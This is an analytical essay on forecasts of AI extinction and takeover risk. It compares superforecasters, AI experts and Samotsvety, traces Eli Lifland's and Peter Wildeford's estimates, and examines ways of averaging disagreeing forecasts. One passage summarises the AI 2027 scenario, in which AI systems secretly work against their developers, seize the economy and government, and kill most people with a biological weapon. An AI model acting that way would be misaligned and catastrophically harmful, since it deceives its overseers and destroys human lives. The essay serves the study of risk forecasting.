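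The groups tied overall, but the results differed widely between subjects. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three are about benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, in mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

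| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underrated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because all four reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in AI. Treating them as one result and using the averages gives a factor of 2.5 in the experts' favour. That is still more than the factor of 1.33 by which survival to 2100 would favour the low extinction forecast.

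Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters were also less wrong about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, which helped their accuracy on the first but hurt it on the second.

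*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier contest with a similar result, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on AI benchmarks. Superforecasters recruited through the prediction platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, and still did in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best-calibrated forecasts. So a group that gives AI catastrophe a higher probability did better than a group of superforecasters at forecasting the speed of AI progress, although the Metaculus crowd's wider record on AI is much weaker.

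A forecaster can underestimate AI progress, for example on Olympiad problems, and still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The median superforecaster gave extinction only a 1% chance even when assuming AGI by 2070. Correcting superforecasters' view of AI progress might therefore raise their estimates several times over, but it would not by itself bring them close to those of the most worried forecasters.

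### Accuracy and guessing what others think

The Institute found that accuracy on these 38 questions was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is the most direct test of the argument from skill so far, but it could have missed a modest relationship. With about 169 people, a correlation needs to be around 0.15 before it is clearly distinguishable from zero. Participants answered only some of the short-run questions, so luck must have had a large effect on their scores, which weakens any correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The result rules out a strong link between accuracy and low estimates, but only among people who volunteered for months of forecasting.

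It is still somewhat surprising that participants with low estimates of extinction were not noticeably more accurate. Expecting no change was a good rule on these questions, so people who generally expect little change should have had an advantage, and they might also have been expected to give low estimates of extinction.

The tournament's earlier results had seemed to favour the low estimates, because the participants who best predicted what others would say were less worried about every risk. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy. The superforecasters who were best at it gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI.

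Intersubjective accuracy, or how well someone predicts a group's answers, can be measured immediately, even for questions about 2100. It probably reflects something useful, because predicting a group's answer requires understanding which arguments its members find convincing and how they weigh them. But it measures knowledge of people. Suppose Ana gives AI extinction a 0.5% chance, Ben gives it 20%, and both assume that others think roughly as they do. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, so Ana will score much better at predicting superforecasters. If the median had been 20%, Ben would have scored better, even if the real danger were the same.

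This kind of projection can't be the whole explanation, because it would favour people close to the median, and the best predictors among superforecasters were well below it. If they were better judges in general, people with low estimates would probably have done better on the settled questions too, but the 2025 study found no sign of that. Settled questions test forecasts against real outcomes, but only over about three years and mostly on subjects other than AI. Neither measure gives much reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, and the one that seemed to could also favour a mistaken estimate if enough people shared it.

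### No suitable comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that AI extinction has no suitable reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that a forecaster can start from. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of other drivers in the same city, and choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international treaties or forced changes of currency. People have proposed comparing AI extinction with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

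They accept that a good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can observe thousands of small impacts, work out how frequency falls with size, and calculate how big an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how AI systems could escape human control.

A forecaster who has neither a reference class nor a theory can only appeal to past success. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. This would not make anyone more worried about aliens, because predicting elections is too different from predicting alien landings. They say the same is true of forecasts of AI extinction. They read the explanations that tournament participants wrote and found mostly the kind of speculation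 that anyone might offer.

Those who object that extinction is a unique event concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and the best answer starts there. Every event is unique if described in enough detail, so forecasters usually break a strange question into less strange parts. For AI takeover, one part is whether anyone will build powerful enough systems. Forecasters' errors on such technology questions are now measurable, as the benchmark results show. Another is whether AI systems will have unintended goals, which researchers can look for in existing systems. A third is whether humans could stop a hostile AI, which has rough parallels in wars between unequal opponents and in what happened to other species when humans arrived.

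The alien example is also weaker than it looks, because the election forecaster in it offers no evidence and listeners already have good reasons to think a landing extremely unlikely. If the same person published a careful argument and several other excellent forecasters found it convincing, the claim would deserve some consideration. Dillon notes some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another. A good record suggests that a person weighs evidence and arguments well, which is some reason to trust their judgment even on an unfamiliar subject, as long as there are some to weigh.

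This answer rebuts the claim that forecasts of AI risk are worthless, but it doesn't make them much more precise. A forecaster who breaks the question into parts still has to choose among comparisons, and there is no track record to show which choice works. The difficulty is more that AI has several reference classes, which lead to very different numbers, than that it has none. In the 2023 study, the sceptics relied on slow historical change and the concerned group on the fate of other species, and their estimates ended up about 170 times apart.

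The objection also undermines low estimates as much as high ones. Another reader of the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies to both sides, since the essay itself says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented subject. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in a footnote that people who want governments to restrict freedom have to justify their numbers, and people who don't want restrictions do not. This principle concerns the burden of proof in politics and doesn't make a low probability more likely to be correct.

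They also say that anyone who gives such estimates any weight should prefer the forecasting experts' figures to the AI experts', because past research found that trained generalists did better than specialists. They wrote this before the 2025 study, in which the two groups did equally well overall and the specialists did much better on AI.

### What nearer questions could show

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on the economy, because skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI developments 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, to find out whose longer forecasts deserve more weight. But even a perfect record on milestones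 wouldn't test forecasters on the questions where the worried and unworried disagree most, such as whether an AI with harmful goals could defeat everyone trying to stop it.

The tournament's next group of questions, which settles in 2030, will test forecasts made almost eight years ahead. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

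## What happened to the estimates of top forecasters who took up AI forecasting full time?

Eli Lifland, first on INFER's all-time ranking, has left the fullest record. In 2022 he gave a 35% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. He doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate of that risk, although he changed his forecast of when AGI will arrive seven times between 2021 and 2025. Peter Wildeford's risk estimates from 2023 and later are probably compatible, though they look different at first. Nuño Sempere doesn't seem to have published an estimate under his own name. Someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still think it will probably go well, so forecasts of its date and its danger need separate treatment.

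### How Lifland reached 35%

Lifland was interested in AI before he was known as a forecaster. He began thinking about AGI in 2018, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in which AI Futures Project, where he now works, traces the history of two members' forecasts.

One of two recorded influences on his 35% was a disagreement with Joe Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI multiplies the probabilities of several steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argued that this method may lead Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers to estimates that are too low. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how likely the world is to reach a state where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how likely it is to avoid a catastrophe.

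The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and Ana gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her probability of catastrophe is

0.8⁶ = 0.26,

or 26%. Ben lists six things that must go right before the world is safe, and also gives each 80%. His probability of safety is 26%, so he puts the chance of never reaching it at 74%. Both gave the same answer to every step. Lifland's complaint explains how he could read the same report as Carlsmith and come out much higher, but Ben's list is as much a choice as Ana's, and nothing in the arithmetic favours either.

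According to Samotsvety's survey post, his teammates' unexpected lack of scepticism had also changed his view somewhat. His 35% then went into the team's aggregate, which therefore counts part of the team's opinion twice.

### What he has said about the danger since

In early 2024 Lifland started drafting a scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, whose blog had done much to make Samotsvety known, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

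In the scenario, an American company automates its own research during 2027, and its AI systems become far more capable than any human by December. Employees notice signs that the systems are working against them. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In one ending, the company doesn't slow down, the AI systems end up running the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down by a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky.

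Lifland discussed the project in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview released in August but apparently recorded before April, because he gives forecasts that the group revised that month. The interviewer recalled that the team had called the race ending the more likely one, and Lifland didn't dispute it. He said the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big points, including whether AI systems would be misaligned.

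That could look like a rise from 35%, but the two aren't comparable. In 2022 Lifland also gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, so his chance of a takeover if it did arrive was about

0.35 / 0.80 = 0.44,

or 44%. The scenario's endings assume more than that. AI has to arrive very early, with two countries racing and only months to spare, and anyone who thinks haste is dangerous should give takeover a higher chance in those circumstances. Lifland could believe that the race ending was more likely than the other without having changed his mind at all.

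He was more definite about extinction, putting the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. He said many of the scenario's authors had been close to 50% when they wrote it. He thought that once AI systems had their own industrial base, keeping people alive would take very little of their resources. They might do it because they cared slightly about humans, or as part of a bargain with distant aliens who did.

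If he still held his 35% for takeover, that answer would put extinction following a takeover below

0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175,

or 17.5%. This is only an upper limit, because "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%. To agree with the superforecasters' 0.38%, he would have to think that about 1% of takeovers end in extinction by 2100, and someone who thought that would hardly describe himself as below 50%. So his view of extinction is probably still well above theirs, by an unknown amount.

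Working on the scenario may have made Lifland more pessimistic. The team tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months, and couldn't produce one that seemed realistic. He called this a valuable exercise. But it involved imagining politics, and the team could have failed because such an outcome is unlikely or because they were poor at imagining it.

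He writes on his forum profile (elifland) that he often changes his mind and doesn't necessarily endorse his past writings, so the 35% may not be his current opinion.

### His forecasts of AGI's arrival

Lifland's dates are much better documented. The table gives the year by which he thought there was an even chance of AGI, alongside Kokotajlo's most recent figure at the time.

| Date of forecast | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Lifland's reason for the change |
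|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 2029 | He had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 2027 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 2027 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 2027 | Early results from the group's model, and better scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills |
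| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | Results from two versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 2028 | Corrections to the model, and a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | Results from a new model |

The 2021 figure was for transformative AI, and the later ones were for AI that beats top human experts at essentially every cognitive task. The later definition is probably more demanding, in which case the table understates how much his opinion changed.

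His median fell by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025. He attributed ten of those years to test results that had surprised both him and the tournament's superforecasters. Another twelve came in the change he reported in January 2024, and he no longer remembers exactly why he made it. Three came at least partly from the influence of the people around him, and the last four mostly from his own group's modelling.

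In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted the views of people who worked on AI safety, because he thought the field selected for those who expected AGI soon. Three years later he was working in that field, and spending time with people who expected AGI soon had affected his own estimate of when it would arrive. He reports both facts himself, but he could recognise this influence and still be subject to it, and it might explain more of the twelve years he can't fully account for.

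Between January 2024 and April 2025, the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians shrank from 11 years to three, as Lifland's moved seven years earlier and Kokotajlo's moved one year later. Kokotajlo's shift was mainly a response to an argument that Lifland was developing with a colleague, so they persuaded each other, though not equally. The imbalance could mean that Kokotajlo had the better arguments or that Lifland was more open to persuasion.

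The later changes are harder to attribute to social pressure. During 2025 Lifland pushed his median back by four years while working full time among people who thought AGI was close. He did so partly because Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, both outside the group, found errors in its model. Lifland accepted some of their points but rejected titotal's view that such modelling has little value. Forecasters who only wanted to defend an early date could have ignored the criticism. However, Kokotajlo moved the same way in the same months, and both men were learning from the same models, so the two changes are not independent.

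Since then the dates have moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland had already said in the interview that his dates might be too late, given a strong new Anthropic model and the growth in revenue from the company's coding tool. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the dates then moved slightly earlier again.

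None of this is much evidence about the danger. Lifland already gave transformative AI an 80% chance by 2100 in 2022. If he now thought it certain and just as dangerous as before, his 35% would rise only to 44%. Whether AGI arrives in 2031 or 2035 would affect his figure for 2100 only if he thought an earlier arrival made AI more dangerous, for instance by leaving less time for safety research. He may well believe that, but he hasn't quantified the effect.

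### Wildeford's figures

In 2023, Wildeford, the superforecaster who later won Alexander's contest, made what he called a very tentative forecast of how the world might look at the end of 2100.

| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, with no explosive growth or existential disaster | 73% |
| A misaligned AI is in sole control | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as abuse of digital minds | 6% |
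| AI does what people want and the future is great | 5% |
| A dictatorship set up by people misusing AI is in sole control | 4% |
| Humans are extinct because of a misaligned AI | 1% |
| Humans are extinct for some other reason | 2% |

The second and sixth rows of Wildeford's estimates together give a 10% chance of the outcome that Samotsvety put at 25% and Lifland at 35%. Only a tenth of that 10% is extinction. Neither Lifland nor the rest of Samotsvety said what share of takeovers would kill everyone before 2100, so Wildeford's answer is useful. One commenter asked him what would be happening to the humans still alive under a rogue AI, and another pointed out that such a future would still be an existential catastrophe.

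His 1% for extinction by misaligned AI is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI of any kind. Comparing his 10% with their 0.38% would make the gap look 26-fold.

A later statement, probably also his, came from a participant in the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. This person put the overall chance of doom at 20–30% and the chance of literal extinction below 5%. If it was Wildeford, his figure seems to have doubled or tripled, but he may have been counting different things. Adding up every row of the 2023 table that describes a disaster, including the moral disaster and extinction from other causes, gives

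9% + 6% + 4% + 1% + 2% = 22%,

which is inside the later range. His estimate of extinction could have stayed at 1% too.

New evidence about the speed of AI progress could also explain the difference between the two sets of numbers. In 2023 Wildeford gave a 28% chance that an AI powerful enough to be a minimal menace, if built by 2070, would cause an existential catastrophe within the following hundred years. His overall figure was lower because he thought the world would most likely look much the same in 2100. If he later became almost sure that such AI was coming, his overall figure would rise towards 28% even if he thought it no more dangerous than before.

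### Sempere, and the forecasters who stayed elsewhere

Sempere ranked second on INFER's all-time list in early 2024. He worked as a researcher at an institute that studies how to quantify uncertainty, then as a consultant, before helping to start Sentinel. He answered Samotsvety's 2022 survey, but the team didn't publish individual answers, so listing him among worried forecasters because of the team's 25% is a guess.

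Most of Lifland's teammates never took up AI as a profession, even though the team put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four. On Samotsvety's results page, where nearly all the entries date from 2023, only two of the 16 members describe AI as their main occupation. Lifland was "figuring out what's up with AI alignment", and Alex Lyzhov was a PhD student in machine learning who forecast mostly on AI. The others worked in areas such as finance, biosecurity and data science. Lifland, the founder who did move into AI, had given a higher estimate than the team as a whole.

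Low estimates are hard to find in the record because a forecaster who studies AI for a few weeks and concludes that the risk is 0.5% has little reason to join an AI organisation, and less reason to publish an updated figure every year. No highly ranked forecaster seems to have taken up AI forecasting full time and then published a low or falling estimate of the danger. But people who already think the risk is high are probably more likely to take such a job, so this is weak evidence about how full-time study affects people's opinions.

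The closest thing to a record of low estimates comes from people who never took up AI forecasting full time, such as the sceptics in the 2023 study, whose estimates stayed low after weeks of work on AI risk. The person who was probably Wildeford thought that many of them had expected AI to matter enormously and had doubted only that it would kill everyone, and guessed that the sceptics would be more worried if asked again. Nobody seems to have asked them, although the superforecasters who answered the 2026 survey were hardly more worried about 2100 than those of 2022.

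Alexander lowered his estimate after the tournament and then helped write *AI 2027*, which shows that someone can work on an alarming scenario after becoming less worried. But he isn't known for a high ranking in forecasting contests, so his case is weak evidence of what skilled forecasters do.

Lifland gave his 35% estimate more than a year before he began drafting *AI 2027*, so that job can't have caused it. His earlier work on AI might have, or the same concern might have led to both the work and the estimate. His forecast changed less after the move than his 29-year shift suggests. Between January 2024, when the scenario work began, and January 2026, his median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035, though it reached 2031 along the way. To find out whether full-time work on AI makes forecasters more worried, researchers would need to compare two groups of skilled forecasters who start with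 similar estimates, only one of which takes such jobs, and ask both groups again every year.

### How the AI forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast by anyone from Samotsvety, but it is awkward to score. Lifland explained in the interview with AXRP why a scenario can't simply describe the most likely event at each point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month, but the chance that it happens at least once in five years is

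1 − 0.97⁶⁰ = 0.84,

or 84%. The authors therefore included some events that they thought individually unlikely. They gave only about 10% or 20%, as Lifland remembered it, to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story.

The scenario's dates weren't Lifland's own forecast either. They were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and the authors kept them after that median moved later, partly because moving every event would have been a lot of work. Lifland's median for AGI at publication was 2031, so his forecast wouldn't be wrong just because nothing extraordinary happened in 2027, although he and the other authors did think 2027 was one of the most likely years.

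In its later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. If that continued, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029, rather than in December 2027 as in the scenario. In early 2026, Lifland's own median for superintelligence was 2036. He expected growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then, which stretches out the later part of his forecast. So how closely events match the scenario over the next year or two may not show whether his dates are right.

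For a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, 70–90% is a good result. But the AI Futures Project chose what to measure, and it can't measure well how much AI speeds up AI research, which is one of the most important quantities in the scenario. The scenario had AI systems raising the pace of software progress by half in early 2026. In a comment on the grading, the group admitted that its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high, because the study that found AI tools slowing programmers down had not yet come out. It put the speed-up in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025, which makes the scenario well over half a year too early on this point. It added that the absolute level was still very uncertain and that this arguably made the grading too harsh.

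Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that other forecasters also overshot somewhat on AI benchmarks. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster benchmark progress than people who expected it later, so if the whole group overshot, those with the earlier timelines probably overshot by more. The article suggests that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their minds much because of this, though particular individuals might need to.

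Benchmark results also can't settle who is right about AGI, because two forecasters could correctly predict every result and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. According to the article, someone can expect very fast progress on benchmarks but think AGI is far away because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. The article describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders expect AGI later than he does.

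Forecasters who study AI full time have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022, Lifland ranked whose AI risk estimates he would defer to. He put people with great judgment who had spent a very long time on the subject first, naming Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra as examples, and his own team second. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reviewed ten AI predictions she had made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of how long a software task AI systems could complete already looked clearly too cautious. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look she found the outcome more ambiguous.

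## Whom should a reader trust when skilled forecasters disagree?

A non-expert reader could follow the group with the longest record, follow the people who have studied AI risk the most, average the groups, or ignore them all and judge the arguments. Each rule is defensible, but none is reliable for AI extinction. Tetlock and his co-authors wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that debates about the long term tend to stall because there is no reliable way to weigh rival claims. A reader can still compare estimates of the same outcome, which makes the choice of rule matter much less, and check whether the remaining disagreement would change what they do.

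The first three rules are forms of deference, which means adopting a person's or group's probability because of who they are rather than because of their reasons.

### What a novice can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He assumed that the novice has no time to become an expert and no opinion of their own worth relying on. The novice can still consider the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them, signs of bias, and their track records.

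Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But Goldman thought they could learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, the first probably knows more. He warned that quick, smooth answers may come only from practice at debating.

This test doesn't settle much about AI. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics and the worried participants mostly understood each other's arguments, and neither side was obviously outclassed. Some exchanges in the 2022 tournament were more lopsided. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that an expert would sometimes cite the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecaster argued better in that exchange, but the expert's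 estimate could still be correct.

Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Many people who estimate AI risk also have an interest in the answer. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which sells AI. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that some people who make such forecasts may not fully believe them and may be partly marketing their product. It is hard to say which way this interest biases their estimates, since a company might want customers to think its product is powerful but wouldn't want governments to ban it.

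Goldman would let a novice choose between experts on the basis of bias if there is strong evidence of bias on one side, none on the other, and the novice has no other basis for choosing. This criterion might favour superforecasters over the staff of AI companies. It is less useful for judging Samotsvety, since most of its members worked in fields other than AI.

### Following the longest record

Goldman thought that experts' past records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore find out later who was right about things that only experts could have known in advance. He added that luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer chosen from thousands, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. Most forecasting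 questions have only two possible answers, so it takes many questions to rule out luck.

A reader who follows this rule would side with the superforecasters, whose scored record covers the most people and the most years. But none of those scores come from questions like extinction. Unlike an eclipse, which everyone can eventually see, an extinction would leave nobody to observe it. In the tournament, accuracy on settled questions had no clear link with beliefs about long-run risk.

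The reader also has to decide which record to use.

| Record | Group that did best | Its forecast for AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of scored questions | Superforecasters | 2.4% for catastrophe (2026) |
| Alexander's 2023 contest | Metaculus | 9.5% for catastrophe (2025) |
| AI benchmark questions in the tournament | Experts | 12% for catastrophe (AI experts, 2022) |
| INFER, 2020 and 2021 | Samotsvety | 25% for takeover (2022) |

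The first three forecasts are for the same outcome, and the highest is five times the lowest. The benchmark record is the most relevant to AI, but it provides the least evidence because it amounts to one surprise about how fast AI was improving. Karger guessed in 2024 that the results would be mixed, with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts perhaps ahead on AI. That is roughly what happened, so the settled questions produced no clear winner.

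### Following those who have studied the subject most

Lifland published a ranking of whose forecasts of AI risk he would defer to, along with Samotsvety's 2022 estimates. From most weight to least, it runs:

1. individuals who seem to have great judgment and have spent a very long time on forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith
2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. a combined forecast from superforecasters
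4. individual AI experts who seem to have great judgment but haven't spent much time on forecasting AI risk

He gave little weight to anything else. He was least sure about the fourth group, which he thought might belong as high as second.

Lifland thought Metaculus rewards shallow forecasting, and he also objected that it takes forecasts from anyone who opens an account rather than from selected strong performers. The second objection looks weak now, because Metaculus beat Samotsvety in Alexander's 2023 contest, held after Lifland wrote his ranking. But Metaculus has done much worse on AI questions than on others, so he may still have been right to discount it on AI.

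Lifland distrusted surveys of AI experts because he thought most experts don't see it as their job to think about very powerful AI, and many lack good judgment. He called their views on the subject incoherent. Michael Dickens's forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives examples from a 2023 survey. The median respondent expected AI to match humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect it to be able to automate all human labour until 2116. Respondents also gave a higher probability to a permanent disaster caused by losing control of AI than to one caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first.

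The best argument for trusting the specialists is that study can correct mistakes. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament, gave an example in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten. One participant thought how an AI could understand causality was a great mystery. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. Many other superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He partly blamed the format, which spread the debate over 59 questions.

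McCluskey also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, but his account suggests that the tournament's AI experts were often not the people Lifland puts first. A reader who wants to follow the most dedicated specialists therefore shouldn't treat the experts' 3% as those specialists' opinion.

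The rule's weakness is that choosing those who have studied AI risk most also selects for worry, since people seldom spend years on it unless they already think it is serious. A novice can count the hours someone has spent but can't easily tell whether they have great judgment. Lifland's ranking is the kind of third-party opinion Goldman had in mind, but he ranked his own team second.

His top specialists don't claim much certainty either. Carlsmith's estimate has shifted with his mood, and Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, calls the arguments about superintelligence speculative, without meaning that they are wrong. Svante Arrhenius's argument was speculative too when he estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, roughly eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. But most speculative arguments are not as good as his, and a novice has no easy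 way to recognise the ones that are.

### Averaging and disagreement between equals

The case for averaging draws on a debate in philosophy about disagreement between peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose Ana and Ben split a restaurant bill evenly and each work out the share in their heads. They are equally reliable at this, but Ana gets $43 and Ben gets $45. Conciliationists hold that Ana should become about as confident in Ben's answer as in her own, because her only reason to prefer $43 is that it is her own answer. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that if Ana did the sum correctly, the receipt supports $43 even though Ben got a different answer.

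A reader comparing AI forecasts has not worked out their own, so even the steadfast view gives them no reason to favour one group. If they consider Samotsvety and the superforecasters equally skilled, which is fair for short-range questions, it seems natural to give both groups' forecasts equal weight.

But if Ben had said $450, Ana would think he had misread the receipt or was talking about a different bill, and she wouldn't split the difference. The usual figures for AI differ by a factor of 66, mostly because the forecasters were answering different questions. The rest of the gap is still a reason to suspect that at least one group's skill doesn't extend to AI, because two groups that are equally reliable on a question shouldn't often be far apart on it. Averaging their forecasts doesn't reveal which group that is.

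### An example with two groups

The method of averaging matters a lot when forecasts are as far apart as the superforecasters' 0.38% and Samotsvety's 25%. The first is for extinction and the second is for takeover, so their average isn't the probability of any one event, and the pair only illustrates the arithmetic.

The ordinary mean is

(0.0038 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.127,

or 12.7%. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the two odds and takes the square root, gives odds of

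√(0.00381 × 0.333) = 0.0357,

which is a probability of 3.4%. Both methods also allow unequal weights. To count the superforecasters three times as heavily, the ordinary mean gives them three-quarters of the total, and the geometric mean raises their odds to the power of 3/4 and Samotsvety's to the power of 1/4.

| Weights | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters count three times as much | 6.5% | 1.2% |
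| Equal | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Samotsvety counts three times as much | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The highest result is 16 times the lowest. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts were only about eight times apart on extinction, so the choice of averaging method and weights can matter as much as the choice of group. People who say only that they averaged the forecasts may be leaving out the decision that most affected their result.

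The averaging method matters much less when the forecasts are for the same outcome. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the most recent figures are 2.4% from superforecasters, 5% from the experts in the 2026 survey and 9.5% from Metaculus. Their ordinary mean is 5.6% and their geometric mean of odds is 4.9%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

### When averaging misleads

Averaging works best when the forecasters have answered the same question independently. The 0.38% came from 88 superforecasters and the 25% from eleven people, but that is no reason to give the first figure eight times the weight. In Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

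He made the point with likelihood ratios. In the earlier example, one unselected team's high estimate multiplied Ana's odds by six and took her from 10% to 40%. If a second team then gives a high estimate too, its effect on her odds depends on

P(second team agrees, given that the first is right) / P(second team agrees, given that the first is wrong).

If the second team would agree with the first 80% of the time whether the first is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and Ana should stay at 40%. If the second team would agree 80% of the time when the first is right and 40% when the first is wrong, the ratio is 2 and she should move to 57%. If the second team were as good as the first and completely independent, the ratio would be 6 and she should move to 80%.

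Samotsvety, the worried participants in the 2023 study and the attendees of the 2026 summit all gave 25%, but many of them had read the same authors. Ana should count them as more than one source but far fewer than three. To weigh them accurately, she would have to know who had read what and how critically, which a novice usually doesn't.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that Goldman's principle doesn't hold in general, because its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and the examples aren't convincing. One reason to take the objection seriously is that people choose whom to follow. If a skilled forecaster reads several reports on AI and adopts the conclusion of one, that choice is some evidence that the report is good, even if the forecaster adds nothing to it. Samotsvety's agreement with Carlsmith's general concern would then carry some weight,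 especially because its members have shown good judgment elsewhere.

Averaging forecasts can also count an opinion twice. Suppose Ana's own estimate is 20% and Ben's is 2%. Ana hears Ben's figure, moves halfway towards it and publishes 11%. A reader who averages the published figures gets 6.5%, which gives Ben's estimate three-quarters of the weight. Averaging their original estimates would have given 11%.

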